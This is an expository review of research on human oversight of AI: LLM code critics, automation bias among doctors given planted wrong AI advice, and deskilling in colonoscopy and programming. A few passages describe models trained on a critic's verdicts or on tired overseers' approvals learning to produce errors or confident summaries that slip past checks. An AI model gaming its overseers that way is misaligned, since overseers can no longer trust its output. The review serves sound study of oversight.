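Another approach is to help the human judge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticize AI-written code. On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid reviewers. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. But they reported some bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with a model reported fewer of these than the model alone and caught about as many real bugs.

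The best recent systems find most planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the two best systems found 71% and 61% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, and the strongest found 57% to 73% of the subtle ones. Two open-weight models tuned for reviewing found almost none. In the selection example, a critic that raised the catch rate for subtle errors from 30% to 65% would halve the number that remain, from 3.5 to 1.75.

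That estimate may be optimistic, because nobody had trained a model to get the planted errors past a reviewer. If developers use the critic's verdicts as a reward, training will push the language model toward errors that the critic misses. A high catch rate can also hide false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

An AI critique can also influence the person who reads it. In a very small study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who worked from the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have agreed more closely only because they had read the same list of problems. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that after AAAI, a large AI conference, added AI reviews in a pilot, respondents preferred them to human reviews on six of nine criteria. But 49.4% agreed that the AI review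 had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

Some work is much easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm 83 × 97 with one multiplication. A persuasive explanation can't make a wrong answer pass that check. A mathematical proof has the same advantage if its author writes it in a formal language that a program can verify.

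Developers can sometimes make other tasks partly checkable. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, the instructions called for quotations from the story and told the judge to trust only those that matched it word for word. This check exposes invented quotations, but not genuine ones taken out of context. Code is harder to check because tests cover only some of the possible inputs.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss methods for evaluating research that break a difficult judgement into smaller ones or have two AI systems debate a claim until the dispute comes down to a point a person can decide. Some of the smaller questions, such as how relevant an experiment is, will still require judgement, and existing methods do not handle results that share an assumption. The researchers propose testing such methods on questions that experts can judge reliably and non-experts cannot. The experts'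 answers would show how many wrong outputs the non-experts accept with and without these methods.

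## Doctors who are given wrong advice by an AI system

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that can show whether experts catch AI errors that other people miss. In it, 27 radiologists read the same 50 mammograms (X-ray pictures of the breast) and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide on the next step in a patient's care. Each picture appeared with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

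| Radiologists | Number | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its staff only on those cases would have concluded that experience made no difference. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones but still got most cases wrong. They had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and Dratsch called it surprising that the suggestions misled them too.

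The effect would probably differ in size in a clinic. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the answers. The published figures also don't show how the same radiologists would have done without the AI's suggestions.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there. Without AI, the inexperienced and the very experienced readers each rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable. With the false marks, the figure fell to 23% for the inexperienced readers and stayed at 63% for the very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so this is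 weak evidence that experts are immune to wrong AI advice.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, they dropped a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one, and in 29 they replaced a wrong judgement with the AI's correct one. The harmful changes were no more frequent under time pressure, but the pathologists' estimates were less accurate.

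### Noticing errors and being ready to object

A doctor who accepts wrong advice may have been unable to see that it was wrong, or may have had doubts and not acted on them. *Signal detection theory* separates the two. Suppose each piece of advice causes the doctor a certain amount of doubt, and the doctor objects when the doubt exceeds a threshold $c$. For right advice, the doubt varies from case to case according to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For wrong advice, the distribution has the same shape but its mean is $d'$ (pronounced "d prime"). Write $H$ for the share of wrong advice to which the doctor objects and $F$ for the share of right advice to which the doctor objects needlessly. Then

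$$H=\Phi(d'-c),\qquad F=\Phi(-c),\qquad d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The quantity $d'$ measures how well the doctor can tell wrong advice from right, which depends on task understanding. The threshold $c$ measures only how much doubt it takes before the doctor objects.

The table shows what happens to 100 pieces of advice, ten of them wrong, with three invented doctors.

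| Doctor | $d'$ | $c$ | Errors caught | Needless objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 14.3 |
| The same doctor after a warning to be careful | 1 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 27.8 |
| One who understands the task better | 2 | 1 | 8.4 | 14.3 |

A warning to be careful gives the doctor no information about the case, so it mainly lowers $c$. A warned doctor catches about two more errors but raises more than 13 additional needless objections. A doctor with better understanding catches more errors than a warned doctor and raises no additional needless objections.

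The warning may still be worth giving. Let $\pi$ be the share of advice that is wrong, $K_M$ the cost of missing an error and $K_F$ the cost of a needless objection. The threshold that minimises the expected cost is

$$c^*=\frac{d'}{2}+\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,K_F}{\pi\,K_M}.$$

If a missed error is nine times as bad as a needless objection, the best threshold for a doctor with $d'=1$ is 0.5, the same as the threshold after the warning. If the developers then improve the AI so that only 2% of its advice is wrong, the best threshold rises to about 2.2, and the doctor catches only about 12% of errors. The share of cases with an uncaught error still falls, from 3.1% to 1.8%. A low catch rate therefore does not prove carelessness or bias, because deferring to a system that is nearly always right can be reasonable. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and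 would have had some reason to raise their thresholds. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes the related concern that radiologists may shift their threshold without noticing when a reading list contains more cancers than usual.

The mammogram results fit this theory. If any wrong rating after a right suggestion counts as an objection, the inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists objected to 20%, 19% and 18% of right suggestions. They corrected 20%, 25% and 46% of wrong ones. Taken at face value, these rates imply a $d'$ of about 0, 0.2 and 0.8. The true values are probably somewhat higher, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion may have chosen another wrong category. The inexperienced radiologists objected to right suggestions about as often as the very experienced ones did, so they were not noticeably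 more timid. But they objected to wrong suggestions much less often, so a warning would mostly have made them reject more suggestions of both kinds.

### Randomised trials with language models

A BI-RADS suggestion is a single category, whereas a language model gives a diagnosis with reasons, and those reasons might help a doctor notice an error or make the error more persuasive. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial of such advice, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could read ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The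 other half could read recommendations to which the researchers had added errors in three of the six cases.

Using the recommendations was optional, and the physicians also had their usual reference sources. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted ChatGPT. Three physicians who did not know which version each participant had received scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The average score was 84.9% with the unmodified advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unmodified advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. Only half of the cases contained planted errors, so if the advice did no harm on the others, it would have lowered the average score on the cases with errors by about 28 points.

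These figures compare wrong advice with right advice. No group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether the physicians with flawed advice would have done better alone. Sánchez notes that it also doesn't show whether the course helped, because all the physicians had taken it. It does show that 20 hours of training were not enough to protect them. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice from a supposed AI system or a supposed human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases, so part of what researchers call automation bias may be how doctors respond to any advice when they are uncertain.

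A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and 72 physicians who had also had AI training. All could consult AI recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light. The researchers based these case ratings on the average of ratings by three language models from different families. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

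In signal detection terms, the benchmark figure is like a warning because it is the same for every case, while the traffic light gives information about the particular case and so can raise $d'$. The physicians received both together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light may also work less well in practice. There is no reason to expect other models to share an error that a researcher planted, but they may well share one that a model made by itself, as models from different developers did on the hardest questions in medical genetics. The confidence interval also includes a very small benefit.

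### Citations that make wrong advice convincing

Many medical AI systems now cite sources for their answers so that doctors can check them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines how 46 physicians working in dermatology used such citations. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they first chose an answer alone. Then they saw the system's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer.

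The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Much depended on the citations when a physician and the system disagreed and one of them was right.

| | Physicians rejected wrong advice | Physicians rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passage seemed to support the advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 28 of 121 (23%) |
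| No passage seemed to support it | 23 of 25 (92%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |

Physicians were less likely to reject advice, whether right or wrong, when a passage appeared to support it, as they would be if they had a higher threshold for rejecting advice. They may also have been worse at telling right advice from wrong, since the rates in the table correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.3 with apparent support and 1.0 without it. That difference is uncertain because the comparison included only 48 pieces of wrong advice. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random, so something else about the questions may have made the wrong answers with apparent support more tempting.

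The system was right on 93% of questions when physicians judged that a cited passage supported its answer, and on 66% otherwise, so it was sensible for physicians to give citations some weight. But a passage can concern the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and noticing this requires much of the knowledge that the physician was hoping to get from the system.

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Pictures explaining the recommendations did not remove the effect.

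### When the AI and the doctor fail on the same cases

An AI system can also mislead doctors by marking nothing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes *errors of commission*, in which people follow incorrect advice, from *errors of omission*, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. The readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked without it, and 39% when they worked with it. With AI, they also spent less time looking at those cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

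A doctor's check may catch some kinds of AI error less often than others. Suppose 95% of cases are routine and 5% are unusual. The AI errs on 2% of the routine cases and 40% of the unusual ones. The doctor catches 80% of the AI's errors on routine cases but only 20% on unusual ones, which are also unfamiliar to the doctor.

| | Share of all cases | AI error rate | Errors the doctor misses | Wrong results, as a share of all cases |
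|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 2% | 20% | 0.38% |
| Unusual | 5% | 40% | 80% | 1.60% |
| Total | 100% | 3.9% | | 1.98% |

In a trial on routine cases, 2% × 20% = 0.4% of results would be wrong. In use, about 2% are wrong, about five times the trial rate, and about four fifths of those wrong results come from 5% of cases.

Knowing the AI's true error rate would not be enough to correct the estimate. The AI errs on 3.9% of all cases, and a hospital that assumed an 80% catch rate throughout would expect 0.78% of results to be wrong. For a group of cases $g$, let $w_g$ be its share of all cases, $e_g$ the AI's error rate and $m_g$ the share of those errors that the doctor misses. The share of wrong results is

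$$\sum_g w_g\,e_g\,m_g=\bar e\,\bar m+\mathrm{Cov}(e,m),$$

where $\bar e$ and $\bar m$ are the averages over all cases. In the example, $\bar e\,\bar m$ is 3.9% × 23%, or about 0.9%. The covariance, which measures how far the AI's errors and the doctor's misses occur in the same kinds of case, adds almost 1.1%. It would be zero if the doctor missed the same share of errors in both groups, and negative if the doctor were most alert where the AI is weakest.

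This also affects where a hospital should put its effort. Catching every error on routine cases would lower the rate of wrong results by 0.38 percentage points. Raising the share of errors doctors catch on unusual cases from 20% to 50% would lower it by 0.6 points.

These rates are invented, but Zhou and colleagues found that people often accept wrong answers to the questions that are hardest for models. A study of nurses suggests that failures that were not linked at first can also become linked. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers describe asking 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to rate how concerned they were about the patients in ten past intensive care cases. When the AI's predictions were most accurate, the participants were 53% to 67% better at distinguishing emergencies from other cases than they were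 without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they were 96% to 120% worse. On that measure, a fall of 100% means that they no longer distinguished the two at all, and a larger fall means that they were more worried about the patients who were not in danger.

The nurses easily handled some cases on their own that the algorithm struggled with, but once they saw its misleading predictions, they made mistakes on those cases too. A hospital that tested the nurses and the algorithm separately would not have found this, and could reasonably have expected each to cover the other's weak cases. The researchers add that experience did not reliably predict who recovered from the AI's mistakes. However, nearly all the participants were students, so this study is a much weaker test of experience than the one with radiologists.

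### When people do better with AI

AI can still help doctors, despite the risk of wrong advice. In the MASAI trial, which Sánchez summarises, a Swedish screening programme randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, as is standard. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), which suggests that radiologists did not overlook many cancers because the AI had failed to mark them. In a trial of colonoscopy, an AI system that marked possible growths on the screen helped doctors find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it.

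These trials are much larger than the experiments with planted errors, and they involved real patients. They measure the benefit of AI in ordinary use, where most of its output is right, while the experiments measure what happens when it is wrong. The two sets of findings are compatible, because AI can improve a screening programme overall and still fail some patients whom an unaided radiologist would have helped.

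Neither trial compared doctors using AI with AI alone. Where researchers have made that comparison with language models, the doctors have often added little. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested closer forms of collaboration with 70 clinicians. According to *AI Consilium*, clinicians who collaborated with the AI did better than those with conventional resources, but not better than the AI alone.

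By the dermatology study's counts, physicians gave the right answer 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with the system, while the system alone was right 87.5% of the time. A physician who always knew which of the two answers to trust would have reached 94%. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where only they were right, but also in 61 of the 171 where only the system was right. If they had always copied the system, they would have been more accurate on average but wrong in all 48 cases where only their own answer was right.

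People and AI can still do better together than either does alone, as McAleese and colleagues found with code reviewers who used an AI critic. This is probably because a programmer can often tell whether a criticism is justified by looking at the line the critic flagged. Sánchez suggests a similar explanation for the results in medicine. A doctor can quickly inspect a region that the AI has marked on a mammogram, but checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it is consistent with research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

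People with little expertise can gain a lot from AI, even if they catch fewer of its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the results of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Much of this improvement disappeared when the lists were biased. Some outputs can be checked without medical knowledge. If an AI system reports that a patient's file records a penicillin allergy and gives the page, a receptionist can check that page, but could not tell whether the antibiotic the system recommends instead is safe for the patient's kidneys.

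## Whether working with AI weakens the skill needed to check it

People usually learn to judge a piece of work by doing that kind of work. If an AI system takes the work over, those who check it may lose that ability or never acquire it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", mainly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. An operator who mostly watches gets little practice in the manual skills needed to stabilise the process, or in understanding how the process works, which is needed to diagnose the fault.

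*The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's first irony, that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes. The automation handles the easy cases, so people are left with the hard ones. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out that something has usually gone wrong by the time a person has to intervene, which is when they need the most skill and experience.

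### Lost skill, unlearned skill and losing track

A clerk who typed in invoices for ten years and now only approves an AI program's entries may have become worse at spotting a wrong total, which would be deskilling. A clerk who joined after the program arrived may never have learned how a credit note differs from an invoice, and would then be missing a skill they never had, not losing one.

A third clerk knows the job well but comes back from lunch to 300 new entries and doesn't know that the program began reading a new supplier's invoices that morning. This clerk has lost *situation awareness*, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as perceiving and understanding the relevant state of one's surroundings. The remote assistant who gave a Waymo taxi the wrong answer about a school bus may have had a similar problem, although investigators have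 not yet said why the answer was wrong.

Researchers have to study each problem differently. They have to compare people's unaided work before and after a period with AI to detect deskilling, and compare people who learned with and without AI to detect skill that was never acquired. Situation awareness can disappear and return within minutes, so researchers have to measure it while the person is supervising the system.

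### Polish doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The usual measure of performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths. From then on, the system was switched on or off each day according to a random schedule. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, while the doctors were getting used to the system.

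The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been.

The random schedule makes days with and without AI comparable, but not the months before and after AI was introduced. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before to 1,382 after, including those with AI. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come, and they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

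The results on AI days also suggest that the patients may have changed. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had AI. If they had only come to depend on the system, we would expect them to do at least as well with it as they did before they had it. A group of patients with fewer adenomas would lower the detection rate both with and without AI. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance.

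Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials of AI in colonoscopy may exaggerate its benefit. The trials compare AI with unaided doctors who use it on other days, and using AI may make those doctors worse at working without it. At the Polish centres, someone who looked only at the second period would conclude that AI had raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%.

If the doctors did get worse, a drop in attention is a more likely cause than a loss of the ability to find adenomas. The doctors still performed many examinations without AI, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in so short a period. They use this argument to rule out a natural trend, but it also counts against a real loss of ability within three months. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it, and cite an experiment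 in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI.

### Norwegian doctors after the AI was gone

A more recent trial measured what happened after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers calculated the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) measuring 5 mm or more.

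The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The less experienced doctors' increase with AI was statistically significant, but neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before AI.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
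| Doctors | 19, each with over 2,000 colonoscopies | 6 with over 1,000, 7 with 100 to 1,000 |
| Examinations with AI per doctor | About 39, not counting the first weeks | About 134 |
| AI at the time of the later measurement | In use on other days | Removed |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma of any size | A polyp the doctor judged to be at least 5 mm |
| Odds ratio, unaided work after against before | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), less experienced 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

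The experienced Norwegian doctors are the closest match to the Polish ones. The lower end of their interval, 0.76, corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The trial therefore makes a lasting decline of more than about five percentage points unlikely, but it could easily have missed a decline of two or three points. Pedersen and colleagues had planned enough examinations to detect a five-point change.

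One significant result and one non-significant result do not necessarily contradict each other. To compare them, take the difference between the logarithms of the odds ratios and divide it by its standard error, which one can work out from the two confidence intervals:

$$z=\frac{\ln 0.93-\ln 0.69}{\sqrt{0.099^2+0.132^2}}\approx 1.8 .$$

A value above 1.96 would be significant at the usual 5% level. The two studies' results may therefore differ only by chance, even before one considers the differences in design.

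Those differences could also explain the results. The Polish doctors knew that the AI would be back on another day, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear after the AI is gone. The amount of exposure fits this explanation. If AI steadily eroded skill, the Norwegians should have lost more, since they had each used it for more than three times as many examinations.

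The Norwegian measure could also have missed a decline in finding small growths, because it excluded polyps under 5 mm. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, those most likely to become cancer, was about the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). Doctors found too few of them to rule out a change, but a similar rate would be expected if they were mainly overlooking smaller growths.

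### What the Norwegian trial shows about trainees

The less experienced doctors' detection rate was 4.4 points higher after the AI was gone than before it arrived, which looks like learning. But the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. Let $p_i$ be doctor $i$'s rate before AI and $n_i$ the number of examinations that doctor performed in the last phase. If no doctor's rate had changed, the group's rate in the last phase would have been

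$$\frac{\sum_i n_i\,p_i}{\sum_i n_i}\approx 35.8\% .$$

The actual rate was 36.3%, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from a change in who did the examinations. This is why the odds ratio, which adjusts for differences between doctors, is only 1.03.

That odds ratio does not account for changes in the patients. Their median age rose from 56 to 61, and the share of patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found polyps less often, fell from 26% to 15%. Both changes make it easier to find a polyp, so they may have hidden some decline in the doctors' performance.

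The trial also can't show whether AI slowed the trainees' learning, because no group trained without it. One might have expected the less experienced doctors to improve in the 17 months, on average, between their first-phase and last-phase examinations, but they may have had little left to learn. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies.

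They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and doctors with high detection rates improved faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. In a review, Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and treated before-and-after comparisons as grounds for a hypothesis, not as proof.

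### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

A person who has never done a task without AI has no earlier performance to compare with. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) therefore randomly assigned people to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once, with or without AI. The 52 participants were mostly professional or freelance programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio.

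Shen and Tamkin gave participants up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio, a Python library. All participants had instructions and could search the web. Half could also ask an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks. All participants then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they understood the concepts, could read code and could find errors in it. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code.

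The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations. With 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is not. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

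The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Fixing some of the errors required understanding how Trio works, which the quiz also tested.

People used the assistant in very different ways, which the average does not show. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the participants into six groups.

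| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for all the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then left the code to the AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
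| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people who relied on the AI to write or repair their code averaged about 33% on the quiz. The other 12, who used it to understand the code or the concepts, averaged about 69%, close to the 67% average among those without AI. Participants who retyped the AI's code did no better than those who pasted it, so spending more time on the code did not help by itself.

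The participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in the subject to begin with. The results therefore don't establish that AI does no harm when people ask for explanations. To find out whether the questions made the difference, researchers would have to assign people at random to different ways of using the assistant. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people.

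The experiment lasted about an hour, and the participants did not need to know Trio afterwards. People who expect to use a library for years have more reason to understand it, and may later learn what they missed at first. On the other hand, Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, which require even less participation than a chat assistant, though they did not test this.

### Experiments in which AI helped people learn

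*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that using AI improved learning. Under supervision, undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, with or without AI. They then took tests without AI. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on factual and conceptual questions, and the advantage remained a week later. Using AI made little difference to the quality of their essays.

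The results may differ because AI did a different job in each experiment. A student learning about a topic can use AI to explain it, and the tests measured knowledge of the material. The programmers were learning by doing, and the assistant could do the work they would have learned from. This would make the results consistent, because the programmers who used AI for explanations also did well.

Studies of other tasks support this distinction between help that explains and help that replaces the work. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without help, then with simulated AI assistance available on request, then without help again. Those who used the assistance in place of their own reasoning tended to develop less skill. Shen and Tamkin also cite a study by Wiles and colleagues of consultants who had no technical background. AI, which Wiles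 and colleagues compared to an exoskeleton, enabled the consultants to do data science tasks, but they lost that ability when they no longer had the AI.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, over a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI doing the work improved more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users linked to teams in two major international programming contests. According to the study, two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted output but differ in the skill they have acquired. An employer who looks only at the output therefore can't tell which of them can check it.

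The study can't show that AI caused the slower progress, because people who were losing interest may have let AI do more of the work. Larger experiments would help, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that researchers rarely have both large samples and good measurements. Records of commercial AI use contain millions of observations but nothing about what people learned, while the experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. None of these studies repeats Shen and Tamkin's design, so their estimate for programmers still comes from one small experiment.

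### The claim that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user who supervises an agent gets less practice at the task and loses track of what the agent is doing, while the agent repeatedly asks for approval. Eventually the user approves requests without paying much attention.

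They add that this may affect the agents too. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train on them, agents will learn to produce what a tired overseer accepts, such as short, confident summaries. This extends the concern that Wen and colleagues' experiment raised about training on human approval. In that experiment, the model changed while the evaluators stayed equally careful. Here the evaluators would also become less careful, which would raise the false acceptance rate further.

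Mitchell and colleagues have good evidence that overseeing agents is difficult. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code that passed its tests was correct. The developers became "cognitively distant from the code they must review". But oversight can be too hard even for someone whose skills haven't weakened, such as when agents produce more code than reviewers have time to read.

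The evidence that oversight reduces people's ability is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues list "deskilling", the Polish colonoscopy study's term, among the documented effects of sustained AI use, but the fall in that study may reflect attention or a change in patients, and the Norwegian trial found no lasting fall. They also cite recordings of brain activity that showed less connectivity while people wrote essays with a language model, but those recordings don't show that people are less able afterwards. Shen and Tamkin's experiment supports the narrower claim that people learn less from an unfamiliar task when they let AI do it.

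None of these people were supervising agents, either. The doctors controlled the camera themselves and looked at the same screen as the AI, and the programmers could see and edit every line. Agents give people less to do, so Mitchell and colleagues may well be right to predict larger effects, but the existing studies neither confirm nor refute this.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often without having followed the earlier steps. They add that agents are improving too fast for research on human attention to keep up. The difference from search engines explains why agents are harder to adapt to, but it doesn't show that people cannot adapt, particularly if they regularly practise the work without AI.

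Another objection is that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that people rarely study such material closely and that explanations may be wrong or too persuasive, as with the dermatologists who accepted wrong advice because a cited passage seemed to support it. Better logs could improve situation awareness more than skill. A note that the supplier has changed is enough for a clerk who knows invoices well, but would not help one who never learned what a credit note is.

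### From using AI to missing its errors

None of these studies follows the same people as they use AI, lose understanding and then miss an AI error. The colonoscopy studies measured what doctors found without AI, not whether they corrected it. Shen and Tamkin asked people to find errors in quiz questions, not in an assistant's output that they had to accept or reject. The experiments that gave doctors wrong advice measured how many errors they missed but did not vary how much they had used AI before.

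Each step is plausible, but the size of the overall effect is unknown. In the signal detection example, a doctor with $d'=2$ caught 84% of wrong advice and one with $d'=1$ caught 50%, with the same number of needless objections. If learning with AI lowered someone's $d'$ from 2 to 1, that person would miss about three times as many errors. Nobody has measured how a lower quiz score translates into a lower $d'$.

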